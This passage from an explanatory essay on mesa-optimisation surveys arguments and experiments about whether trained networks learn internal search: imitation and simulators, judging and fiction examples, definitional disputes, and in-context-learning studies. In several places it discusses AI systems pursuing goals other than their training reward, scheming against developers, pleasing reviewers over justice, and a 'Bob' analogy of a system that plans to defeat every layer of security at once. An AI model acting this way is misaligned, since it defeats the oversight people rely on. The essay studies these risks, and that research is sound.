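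Cohen and Hutter compare two models the inner optimiser might have of its own actions. The simpler model covers only the computation that leads up to the prediction. The other also covers effects the computation might have on the world through its hardware. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because the actions have had no visible effect outside the computation before it ended. Cohen and Hutter expect the inner optimiser to have the simpler model. If so, the network would optimise only its own calculations.

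### Simulated people

Another reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that people use "GPT" for two different things, and defended calling one of them a "simulator". The word comes from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who applies it to any model trained to predict data of this kind. Such a model can produce new text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions, much as a weather simulation computes each hour from the one before.

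If this picture is right, the premise that the reproduced reasoning drives the model's output may be false. A simulated person can have goals while the network that simulates them has none, or has only the goal of predicting well. The same network can continue a sermon or a ransom note, or write both sides of a quarrel between people who want opposite things. On this picture, the network contains optimisers as the chess predictor does, and the input text determines which one runs.

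Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must have the ability to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning procedure must be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what the actions do, and that it returns only a plan. It might work out which emails to send and which payments to make in order to have computers built, but they won't be built unless something carries out the plan.

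This is right about plans that stay inside the network. But if the network is imitating a person at a keyboard, and a program carries out whatever it types, then the plan's first step is also the network's output. The simulated reasoning then determines what happens, at least until the text moves on to somebody else. In that case, Cohen and Hutter must rely on their other answer, that the planning would be human-like, "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and wouldn't use every resource it could seize.

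Developers also now choose deliberately which character a language model plays. After the model has learned to predict text, they train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that the later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the language model is like an actor or author, and the user is talking to what is roughly a character in a story the model is writing.

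If one character speaks in nearly all of a model's conversations, its aims come close to being a lasting objective, and the premise that simulation cast doubt on becomes more plausible again. The proposal still doesn't show that the Assistant searches for anything. *The persona selection model*, a summary by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives the example that Claude once promised to bring the company's staff their snacks in person, dressed in a blazer and tie. That fits a model writing lines for a human character, but it fits equally well if the model writes them by learned rules, without planning.

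### Optimising without being dangerous

None of this settles whether an imitator that optimises would be harmful, but Cohen and Hutter argue that it would not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let it die out if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anybody, and training pushes towards good imitation.

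The first half of this argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody has had such power and so there is no record of how people behave with it. An imitator that somehow acquired it would be acting far outside its training data. Cohen and Hutter's case is better read as a reason to think that imitation wouldn't lead a system to seek such power.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument they attribute to David Krueger. Achieving something in the best possible way may be a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would, so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and plan better than any person. This is the compression argument applied to human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter reply that the two ideas are easy to tell apart, since no human has ever planned by taking over the world first, and that training would correct a model that confused them. Their reply seems right about the end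 result of training if the data are good enough, but it applies less to the earlier stages, since a network could learn to plan in general before it learned how people limit their planning.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a system trained purely by imitation to do better than the people it imitates. A system that predicts people could in principle do better, because it might predict what some future person would write, but its output would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

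So a task could make mesa-optimisation likely but fairly harmless. Cohen and Hutter do not offer this reassurance about agents trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over the long term. How far Mikulik's argument applies to his two examples also depends on whether the task is to match people or to score well.

### Judging criminal cases

A developer could train a network to match human output by giving it the files of past criminal cases and rewarding it for predicting the sentence the judge passed. Judges have goals when they sentence, such as keeping the punishment in proportion to the harm, protecting the public and treating like cases alike.

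Whether the network would need those goals depends on how much of the outcome they explain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the offence and the defendant's record determine the sentence in 95 cases out of 100. A network that learns only which sentence goes with each offence and record gets those 95 right, and reproducing the judge's reasoning could gain it at most five more. Those five are the unusual cases, where a judge has to weigh things that don't normally conflict. People would most want to know how the network decides these cases, but the training data has the fewest examples of them.

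If the network also has to predict the judge's written reasons, it has much more reasoning to match, and it can use each sentence it writes when producing the next. But a judge may decide the outcome first and find the justification afterwards. A network that predicts the text well would then have learned to justify rulings, which is a different skill from reaching them.

The rulings also come from more than one judge. If some judges are lenient and others severe, a good predictor has to represent both kinds, and it will vary its answer with any clues in the case file about which judge is hearing the case. It is then hard to say that the network itself has any particular judge's goals. A human-like reasoner is easier to imagine in a network trained on the rulings of one person, or of a court whose members reason similarly.

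Suppose the developer instead has the network propose rulings, asks reviewers to grade them, and trains it by reinforcement to get high grades. The network could please the reviewers by reasoning as a good judge would, or by learning what they tend to like, perhaps a confident tone or the sentence they expected. If it searches, it might search for rulings that reviewers will approve, an objective that could diverge from justice when reviewers are easy to impress. This version suits the argument about reusing machinery, because people are now part of the network's surroundings and it has to predict and influence them. Mikulik's argument fits the training on past rulings much better, because it assumes that training rewards matching human output, which this training no longer does.

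Real systems combine the two kinds of training. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that training holds close to a purely predictive model. In its usual form, the training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the predictive model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's choices have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the penalty for moving. With a very large β, the network keeps predicting what people would write, while with a small β it does whatever earns the reward. The argument from human work could therefore apply much better to one network than to another, even if both judge the same cases.

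### Writing fiction

In a detective story, the poisoner wants to avoid being caught, while the author wants the reader to suspect the gardener until the last chapter. Knowing both aims can help in predicting the next sentence. The poisoner washes the cup to hide her crime, and the author has the narrator mention it only in passing to keep suspicion on the gardener.

A novelist chooses words to serve only the novelist's own aims. The novelist also reasons about the characters' aims, but will let a clever villain make a stupid mistake if the plot needs one. So a network that reproduced the reasoning behind fiction would reason as a novelist does, and one that chose words to further the villain's aims would soon start predicting badly. If novelists work by comparing possible plots for their effect on a reader, a network that reasoned like them would come close to the 2019 definition of an optimiser.

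Cohen and Hutter apply the same thought to a worry they find in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, that a language model might take itself to be a superintelligence in a story and act like one. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can describe a plan that succeeds in the story, but it wouldn't work in the real world. Yudkowsky's point that a predictor can be more capable than the writer does little to weaken this reply, because training rewards the network for giving the character the same flawed plan the writer would have given.

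It is less clear that a network could reproduce how authors work. Yudkowsky makes the general point that people spend hours or days on much of the text that a model has to predict in a limited number of steps. Novelists also revise, and one who thinks of a better ending can go back and plant a clue in the first chapter. A network that writes from beginning to end has to produce the clue first. To predict it, the network would have to anticipate an ending that the author may not have thought of when first writing the chapter. In a sense, the network would be planning further ahead than the author did, but it wouldn't be reproducing the author's reasoning.

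Training may not reward planning a plot much, either. Most words in a novel depend on the sentence and scene around them, and few depend on the ending. A network could predict nearly all of the text well without doing any such planning, just as it could predict most prison sentences from the offence and the criminal record. But a judge usually has a narrow range of acceptable outcomes to choose from, while almost any page of a story could lead to thousands.

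The table compares these tasks with the two games. The placings are rough judgements. The placing for chess is for a network that plays to win, since one that predicted human moves would be much closer to human work.

| Task | Variety and branching | Closeness to human work | Likely objective of a learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Very low; a few rules give perfect play | Low; training rewards winning | None needed |
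| Chess, played to win | Very high, under fixed rules | Low; training rewards winning | Winning, or a stand-in such as material |
| Court judgement, trained on past rulings | Low in routine cases, high in unusual ones | High; training rewards matching the judge | The judge's aims, if any one judge's |
| Court judgement, trained on reviewers' grades | The same | Medium; people set the grade but not the answer | Approval, or whatever tends to earn it |
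| Fiction, trained on human texts | Very high, with few fixed rules | High; training rewards matching the author | The author's aims, with the characters' aims beneath them |

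## Why the argument is called speculative, and what would test it

The placements in the table above are guesses, because neither argument includes a way to measure how varied a real task is or how close it is to human work.

### What the 2019 paper left open

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons for not including experiments. An experimenter in 2019 would have needed an artificial set-up designed to produce a learned optimiser. It would then have been hard to tell whether the set-up had produced one, because researchers could see little of what happened inside a network and had no general, precise definition of an optimiser to check it against.

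The second reason still applies even though the paper opens by defining the word. The definition sets no minimum number of options and doesn't say what makes an objective "explicitly represented". It settles easy cases, such as a route planner, but leaves many networks undecided.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* is also unsure what would follow if a network did search. Its concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and it assumes in a footnote that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. The paper calls this assumption reasonable, but finds it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. A system might pursue one objective consistently without searching, or search without pursuing any objective consistently. Critics have since questioned the assumption on both points.

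"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the simplifying assumptions in its toy model "questionable". It says that a search for the shortest program would plausibly produce an optimiser, but that this is less clear for realistic training methods. It states as certain that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and says that nobody knew whether future ones would.

### Why the argument from human work is weaker

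The toy model at least defines its quantities and predicts the direction in which the balance shifts as one of them grows. An experimenter can therefore increase the number of training tasks and check for that shift. Mikulik's comment about criminal judgements and fiction includes no similar quantity that an experimenter could vary.

The phrase "close to something distinctly human" is ambiguous. It could mean that people produce the output, or that producing it takes a kind of reasoning only people do. Tax assessment is as human as sentencing in the first sense, but much less so in the second, since an assessor mostly follows published tables. Unless somebody fixes the meaning before testing, a defender of the argument can explain away any failed test by saying that the task wasn't human enough.

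The comment also gives no probability, network size or baseline for comparison, and "not implausible" is compatible with almost any result. The argument holds only if all five of its premises are true. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but Mikulik himself doubted one premise and agreed that another fails for most training objectives.

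### Selection and control

The dispute about definitions began almost at once, when Abram Demski responded to the forum version of the paper with *Selection vs Control* (2019). Demski, whom Filan credited with the bottle cap example, argued that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of thing.

A selection process tries out options, evaluates each one, and outputs the best it has found. Only the final output matters, so trying a bad option just wastes time. A controller gets a single attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and keeps adjusting its course but can't go back and fly a different route. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control.

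Excluding control disposes of bottle caps, but it also removes much more capable things. Plants achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings without any apparent target represented inside them. A guided missile might track its target in a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. It would then represent what it is aiming at and work out how to get there, yet it would have no goal in the paper's sense, because it never compares two courses. (Demski says he isn't sure how actual missiles work.)

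A chess program combines control and search. Playing a game is control because the program can't take back a move, but it picks each move by search. Demski called this the best way we know to build very powerful controllers, which gives some reason to expect search in capable systems. But he thought that systems start to resemble agents before they use search in this way.

He also described how a searcher can gradually become a controller. As evaluating each option takes more computation, a searcher can try fewer of them, until it has to produce a single good option without trying any first and is purely a controller. This matters for the argument from variety, because a varied task can also take a lot of computation to simulate. Variety would then favour search, while the computation required would favour control. The toy model includes that computation only as a limit on how much the network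 can search.

Demski wanted people to study both kinds, and he didn't claim that the paper had drawn its line in the wrong place. He ended by saying he was probably still somewhat confused about the matter.

Later that year, Matthew Barnett went further in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* He argued that humans, the standard example of mesa-optimisers, don't meet the definition. People usually weigh three or four alternatives at most, and heuristics do most of the selecting by suggesting those few. He also saw little reason to think that the brain compares them against an explicit objective. Commenters answered that people do sometimes search deliberately, such as when planning a terrorist attack or trying to get out of debt. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hubinger similarly said that the brain clearly searches at least some of the time, and that people may use search to revise the heuristics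 they otherwise rely on.

One commenter used a story about three prisoners to explain why occasional search could matter. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never plans an escape, but she would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning his escape. Five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999 per cent certainty. They won't hold Bob, because he will arrange for all five to fail at once, so the prison has to guard against him as it would against Alice.

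If this is right, a network doesn't have to search all the time to be a concern, and finding only heuristics at work on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a search that runs on a few unusual ones.

### One network, several verdicts

Barnett's other complaint concerned Chests and Keys, a simple game he had designed in which an agent moves around a maze collecting keys and is rewarded for opening chests with them. *Institutional AI* reports an experiment with such a game. Agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys still collected every key in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where only half the keys were useful.

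Barnett imagined a small network that behaves like this by following a rule. It heads for a key if one is in sight, and otherwise moves along the wall. On the usual reading of the 2019 definition, this network is not an optimiser, because it only applies a heuristic. But its last layer scores every possible move, and the system makes the highest-scoring one. Barnett acknowledged that this is a selection, but thought it was the only one. Someone determined to call the network an optimiser could say that it searches its possible outputs for the one that scores best. The definition leaves open whether the scores amount to an objective.

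By Demski's distinction, the network is a controller that steers towards keys much as a thermostat steers towards a temperature. Wentworth, who counts any general method of solving problems as search, would presumably say that the network doesn't search, since it can do only one thing. Shah's looser standard is met if it makes sense to describe the network as pursuing a goal. It does make sense here, and the goal is keys, which is not what the training rewarded. The same network is therefore a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective under one definition and a harmless-sounding set of rules under another.

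Barnett proposed to stop arguing about search and talk instead about "malign generalization", in which a system trained for one result produces another that is worse than complete failure. Shah strongly agreed. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers as the paper defined them, but he expected them to show malign generalization anyway. He added that Barnett had written the post just after talking with him, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

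In his reply, Mikulik separated two claims that the paper had treated as one. He was happy to drop the claim that advanced systems are well described as optimisers. He thought the main point was the other claim, that a system's own goals will in general differ from the reward that shaped it.

This concession limits the conclusions that the arguments about tasks can support, because they are arguments that training will favour *search*. A quite uniform task could still produce a controller, as the task of keeping a room warm produced thermostats. If a network can have the wrong goal without searching, a task that is too simple to need search may still be unsafe to train on.

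### How confidence moved

In 2020, Demski saw significant evidence that mesa-optimisation was already common in reports of networks that kept getting better at a task after their parameters had been fixed. After a discussion, he decided the reports were only a small amount of evidence. Shah had objected that a network has to use what it observes to act well, and that this is no more surprising than a network playing the video game Pong by looking at where the ball is.

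When Filan asked Hubinger the following year how often the networks we train are mesa-optimisers, he replied, "I have no idea." He called it an open research problem and guessed that most systems of the time weren't. His example was OpenAI Five, which played Dota. It clearly behaved as if it wanted to win, but he suspected that it was mostly a collection of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent internal objective. On AXRP he still gave the paper's reasons for expecting search in general: it generalises well and is a relatively simple procedure.

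*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenged the second of those reasons in 2022. It concluded that the computation search requires makes it much less likely to arise than people commonly believed. The post acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings. Its conclusion also covers only selection in Demski's sense, so training might still favour controllers, including elaborate ones that represent the outcomes they steer towards.

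In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the link between search and goals. The paper mainly responds to a different argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They describe an imaginary hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

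This system searches and has an explicit objective, but Belrose and Pope doubt that it would pursue the goal of fewer lawsuits in any flexible or creative way, even if N were enormous. The classifier has learned which features distinguish safe plans from risky ones in past records. A very wide search would find plans that exaggerate those features, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Nothing would lead the search to a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

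The example answers one of the questions in the 2019 footnote by showing that search isn't sufficient for coherent pursuit of a goal. It is harder to say how often learned optimisers would fail this way, because the failure depends on a scorer that is accurate only for familiar plans. In chess, checkmate is the same in strange positions as in familiar ones, and wider search does make a program pursue it more effectively. Belrose later described this part of the essay as a fallback for readers who didn't accept its main point about counting.

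By 2026, some writers were presenting the hypothesis almost as a finding. *Institutional AI* calls mesa-optimisation likely in capable systems, in a sentence that repeats considerations from the 2019 paper but omits the words "we hypothesize" and the warning about questionable assumptions. It supports the claim with a single reference and reports no measurement of how often networks search.

In the toy model, preparing separate policies for N situations takes N times as much training effort as preparing one. *Institutional AI* also makes a stronger claim, that direct storage needs "exponentially more parameters", but gives no derivation. A few lines later it calls the same idea a hypothesis whose mathematical possibility other papers have explored.

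The overstatement does little damage to the paper's proposal to govern groups of AI agents through outside rules, monitoring and sanctions, because that proposal needs only the possibility that a model has goals of its own. But the sentence is not evidence that varied tasks produce optimisers, since it only restates the original conjecture. EleutherAI, a research group whose long-term aim is to detect dangerous cases of mesa-optimisation before deployment, describes the phenomenon on its website as "minimally studied and poorly understood".

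### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Researchers cannot tell whether a system is an optimiser just by watching it. Hubinger and colleagues explain part of the difficulty with the *behavioural objective*, the objective that a system appears to pursue. Every object has one, even a brick, which perfectly achieves the objective of doing exactly what it does. An observer can therefore always find some objective that fits a system's behaviour, so a good fit is not evidence of how the system works.

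The difficulty remains when the objective is sensible. Moving the agent trained on red exit doors to mazes with blue doors and red objects shows what it heads for, but not how it chooses its route. A network that compares routes and one that follows learned rules could both end up at the same red object.

Networks that behave alike in training can also perform very differently on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks were almost perfect in training but got less than 53 per cent of new examples right, when guessing would get 50. An ordinary network that did equally well in training got 98.5 per cent. The two kinds of network often lay close together in parameter space.

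Belrose and Pope use this to argue that gradient descent reliably avoids the bad networks, and it seems to be good evidence for that. It also shows that a perfect training record reveals little about a network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar observation about rival theories of what will motivate powerful AI. These theories variously predict that it will pursue reward, have many habits tied to particular contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards.

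This problem affects the argument from human work most. Belrose and Pope hold that talk of an AI's goals is only a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. They predict that a network that models goal-directed data well will act as if it had similar goals. So they and Mikulik could both expect a network trained on a judge's rulings to hand down sentences as if it cared about public safety. They would disagree about whether anything inside the network weighs public safety, and no number of its rulings could show who was right.

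Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. A network that had only memorised its training mazes would fail in new ones. In the hash game, where nothing about a position shows whether it is good, a network that won almost every one-player game would almost have to be working through the possibilities, but few realistic tasks are so hard to do well without search.

### Finding an objective and changing it

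If a network chooses by scoring options against an objective, finding that objective and changing it should make the network pursue the new one. In the maze example, changing "exit" to "red object" should make the network take a sensible route to a red object, even in mazes where it has never gone to one before. If the change only made the network navigate worse, that would show that the edited activity affects navigation, but not that it represents an objective.

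A system could pass this test cleanly with or without search. A thermostat represents its target temperature explicitly, and turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains, but it doesn't compare possible actions. Passing the test shows that the system represents a goal and uses it, which would satisfy Shah, but the 2019 definition also requires search.

A failure is also ambiguous. Belrose and Pope argue that training puts little pressure on a network to keep its goal separate from the machinery that achieves it, because the network would then have to carry knowledge useful only for goals it doesn't have. A network could therefore search for exits using shortcuts that work only for exits, and the search would stop working if its goal were changed.

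Researchers may also misread what they find. Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written program for crossing a maze. One variable, named "my_utility", holds the length of the path, and another, named "my_maximizer", contains a function that *minimises*. The names suggest that the program looks for the longest route, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the reverse of what the name says, and that a tool which revealed the names but not the workings would mislead its user. Similarly, a probe that finds "distance to exit" in a network's activity may mislead researchers until they discover how the network uses it.

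### Catching the comparison

To test whether a network's choice depends on comparing scored options, a researcher could lower the score of the favoured route and check whether the network chooses the runner-up instead. A better test would change a predicted consequence, for instance by making the network represent a wall across one route, and check whether that route's score falls and the choice changes. The network in Chests and Keys also scores every move, but it does so using a rule about visible keys that doesn't involve predicted consequences.

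A positive result here would come closest to showing that a network meets the 2019 definition, though people could still disagree about how many options it must evaluate to qualify. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats this as a matter of degree, with systems that evaluate millions of candidates at one end and a thermostat at the other. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place or used inputs on which the network wasn't searching.

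### Giving the network longer to think

Some networks can run for extra steps before they act, so one test for search is whether the extra steps improve their performance. A network that searches should improve because it can consider more options or longer plans, and it should improve most on hard problems. A rule that gives its answer in one pass gains nothing from being run again. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing how the network encodes information internally.

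Gains from extra time are also easy to misread. They show that the network is doing some computation in sequence, but search is only one kind of sequential computation. Long multiplication, for example, takes many steps and goes better if you have time to finish, but it involves no search.

A system may also be searching even if more time doesn't improve its performance. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that search can make performance worse even when the system predicts the consequences of its actions very accurately. The cause is overestimated values. If all the options are equally good but the estimates contain random errors, the system picks the option it has overrated most, and the more options it considers, the larger that error is likely to be. Making several estimates of each option's value and using the lowest largely fixed the problem.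 The systems in the paper had search built in, but a learned search with the same weakness might gain nothing from more time. Training might eliminate search for the same reason, even on a task with plenty of variety.

### Raising the number of tasks

The obvious way to test the argument from variety is to train the same kind of network on more and more tasks and look for the point at which search appears. The toy model predicts that there is such a point, but not where it is. In the model, search appears all at once if every bit of it is equally hard to learn, but gradually if later bits are harder than earlier ones.

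The formula also predicts that more training on the same set of tasks should not turn a searching network back into one that runs on heuristics. The training total P adds the same amount, P/N, to every possible arrangement, so it doesn't affect which arrangement is best, provided that P is large enough to produce the search at all. If more training did turn the network back, something in the model would have to be wrong, most likely its assumption that the tasks have nothing in common.

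Success on new tasks isn't enough to show that a network has learned to search. A network trained on a thousand card games might play an unfamiliar one well because it recognises the game's resemblance to whist, which it already knows how to play, without searching for good moves. The experimenter varies the number of tasks, but still needs one of the internal tests to establish what has changed in the network.

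Testing whether closeness to human work matters needs a different comparison, in which variety stays the same. A researcher could train two identical networks on the same criminal case files, one to learn the sentences that judges passed and the other to learn sentences from an artificial formula that is equally hard to predict. Mikulik's suggestion would have its first real support if only the first network weighed something like proportion or public safety, and if changing how much it weighed them shifted its sentences as it would a judge's. Matching the difficulty would be the hard part, since judges are inconsistent in ways that a formula isn't.

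The table sets out what various results would mean, if other researchers could repeat them.

| Result | Argument from variety | Argument from human work |
|---|---|---|
| Search appears only above a certain number of training tasks, with everything else fixed | For | No bearing |
| Networks handle very varied new tasks, and thorough internal tests find no comparison of options | Against | No bearing, unless the tasks imitate people |
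| Search appears after training on one narrow task | Against variety as a requirement, though compression could explain it | For, if the task imitates people and a matched artificial task gives no search |
| More training on the same tasks replaces search with heuristics | Against the toy model | No bearing |
| With variety equal, only the network trained on human decisions weighs human-like aims | Little bearing | For |
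| With variety equal, both networks work in the same way inside | Little bearing | Against |
| A network matches people's decisions, but changing its apparent aims has no effect on them | Little bearing | Weakly against, since the real aims may lie elsewhere |
| Extra runtime computation improves choices, mostly on hard problems | Weakly for, if the gain grows with variety | Weakly for, if the gain is larger than on a matched artificial task |
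| A network competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting | No bearing without internal tests | No bearing without internal tests |

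## Experiments that vary the range of training tasks

Several groups have trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on varying numbers of tasks. A transformer's attention layers let each position in the input draw on earlier ones, so the network can learn a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

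### A regression problem as input

In the experiments closest to the toy model, each task is a hidden set of weights. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, so that the answer is twice the first number minus the second. The network receives two solved examples and a question:

(1, 0) → 2,  (0, 1) → −1,  (3, 2) → ?

The right answer is 4. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues used eight numbers instead of two, gave up to 16 examples, and added random noise to the answers. Before training, they drew M sets of weights at random, and every training sequence used one of these sets with fresh inputs. M is the number of tasks, and they could change it while keeping the total amount of training the same.

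They compared the network with two ideal strategies. The *memorising* strategy keeps a list of all M sets of weights. It finds each set's total squared error on the examples, E, and averages the sets in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. No strategy does better on the training tasks. *Ridge regression* keeps no list. It calculates the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + σ²|w|²

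where the sum runs over the examples and the last term stops w from following the noise too closely. This is the best strategy for new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

With σ² at 0.25, as in the experiments, ridge regression estimates the weights in the example as 1.6 and −0.8 and predicts 3.2. This is a little low because two noisy examples provide little evidence about the weights. If the memorising strategy's list contains (2, −1), it predicts almost exactly 4. But if the list contains only (2, 1) and (−1, −1), it selects the first, which fits better, and predicts 8.

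### Where the network stopped memorising

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's errors closely matched those of the memorising strategy, so it did well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks it did better on new ones, and with tens of thousands it nearly matched ridge regression. It lost some accuracy on the training tasks as a result, even though it was trained only to do well on those.

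Raventós and colleagues then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. With a few thousand tasks, the extra training brought the network closer to memorising them, as one would expect. But between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though each task still appeared in thousands of training sequences. In a smaller network, the reversal came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

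Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network might still be memorising, but imprecisely. They blurred each entry in the memorising strategy's list by whatever amount gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred version of the strategy.

Some of their other results agree with what Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019. A penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold but also made the network less accurate. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, which fits the idea that a network with limited capacity has to find a compact method. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights per task, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

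The experiment found a threshold, as the toy model predicts, but regression is about the most favourable case for the model. The main dispute over the model was how much extra knowledge a search needs for each new kind of situation. In regression it needs none, because one formula solves every problem, so the experiment doesn't help settle that dispute.

It is also unclear whether the network changed from heuristics to search. The memorising strategy scores a list of alternatives against the examples, while ridge regression can get its answer from a formula, so the memorising strategy sounds more like the 2019 definition of an optimiser. The comparison covers only the network's answers, so it doesn't show whether the network carried out either procedure.

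### When further training undoes it

In several experiments, more training on the same tasks has made networks switch from a general method back to stored answers. The toy model implies that this shouldn't happen.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled pictures and one without a label, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one. A transformer could copy the label from a matching picture or memorise each character's label, which never changed during training. To find out which method it used, the researchers gave it inputs with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, where only copying would work.

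The ability to copy appeared and then slowly faded, while the network's loss on the training task continued to fall. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. The fading surprised them because copying was enough to solve the training task completely. When the network had more characters to learn, the ability peaked higher and faded more slowly. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent the fading.

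Copying a label from a matching picture barely counts as search, so this result bears on mesa-optimisation only indirectly. But Raventós and colleagues saw the same pattern in regression, where their networks below the threshold first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed one explanation for both the threshold and the fading. They trained transformers on regression, on labelling items, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In their account, training weighs how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is. After T training steps on M tasks,

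log-odds of memorising = γT^(1−α) · ΔL(M) − ΔC(M)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's error is on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. The memorising strategy's data includes its whole list, so ΔC grows with M. The constants α and γ describe how fast evidence builds up during training, and a third constant, inside ΔC, sets how heavily complexity counts.

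Early in training, T is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network uses the simpler, general strategy. As T grows, the memorising strategy's better fit starts to outweigh the penalty. With only the three constants fitted, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs (average R² of 0.97 in regression, where 1 is a perfect match). It also explains why wider networks tended to memorise more, since the fitted complexity penalty shrank as width increased.

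Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

T* = [ΔC(M) / γΔL(M)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio ΔC/ΔL would quadruple the time. Adding tasks raises the penalty and shrinks the advantage in fit, so the time soon becomes very long.

These results reverse the toy model's assumption that search is harder to learn than heuristics. Here the general method is easier to learn and usually comes first, and the network replaces it with the list only if training goes on long enough. These experiments therefore support the 2019 paper's compression argument better than they support its toy model. They also mean that what a network will do depends on the length of training as well as the variety of tasks.

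Raventós and colleagues reported that, above the threshold, longer training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues instead found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, which suggests that the threshold may be where the drift becomes too slow to notice. They add that if the two strategies give nearly the same answers, the drift might never end in memorising.

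*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives some support to the idea that there is a real limit on the number of training tasks beyond which a network never turns to memorising. It hypothesises that this limit is about 7,000 tasks in its own set-up. Below the limit, the time to memorise was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance from it, so a network trained on 6,000 tasks should take about four times as long as one trained on 5,000. The hypothesis is an extrapolation, and no finite training run could confirm that a network would never memorise.

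Other recent work finds the same contrast in simpler systems. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100, although the training error falls in both cases. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared two kinds of learner while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 and keeping the total number of training prompts fixed. For both, the gap in performance between training tasks and new tasks narrowed. The kernel learner also got worse on the training tasks, while the other, which learns its own features, mostly just improved on new ones. How much accuracy a network loses on its training tasks as it becomes more general therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the tasks.

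*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that a network trained on diverse tasks first learns what the tasks share, and then learns their differences much faster. This is relevant to the toy model's assumption that tasks have nothing in common. A commenter on the 2019 paper had made a similar point about pre-training.

### Gradient descent inside the network

A network that gives the same answers as ridge regression might compute them in many ways. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) described parameters that make a single attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. It reported that training transformers made only of attention layers produced parameters that matched this design.

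Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. Each item is a list of numbers, and a hidden rule W turns each item into the next, with some noise. The researchers drew a new W for every sequence. They proposed that the network builds a temporary model of the rule, Φ, and improves it by gradient descent on

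L(Φ) = ½ Σ |sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ|²

where the sum covers the pairs of neighbouring items seen so far.

For example, suppose the input is the sequence 1, 2, 4, and the hidden rule is to double. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first gradient step gives Φ = 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75. Multiplying the last item by Φ gives predictions of 4, 6 and 7, which approach the correct answer of 8. If each layer performs one step, a deeper network gets closer to 8.

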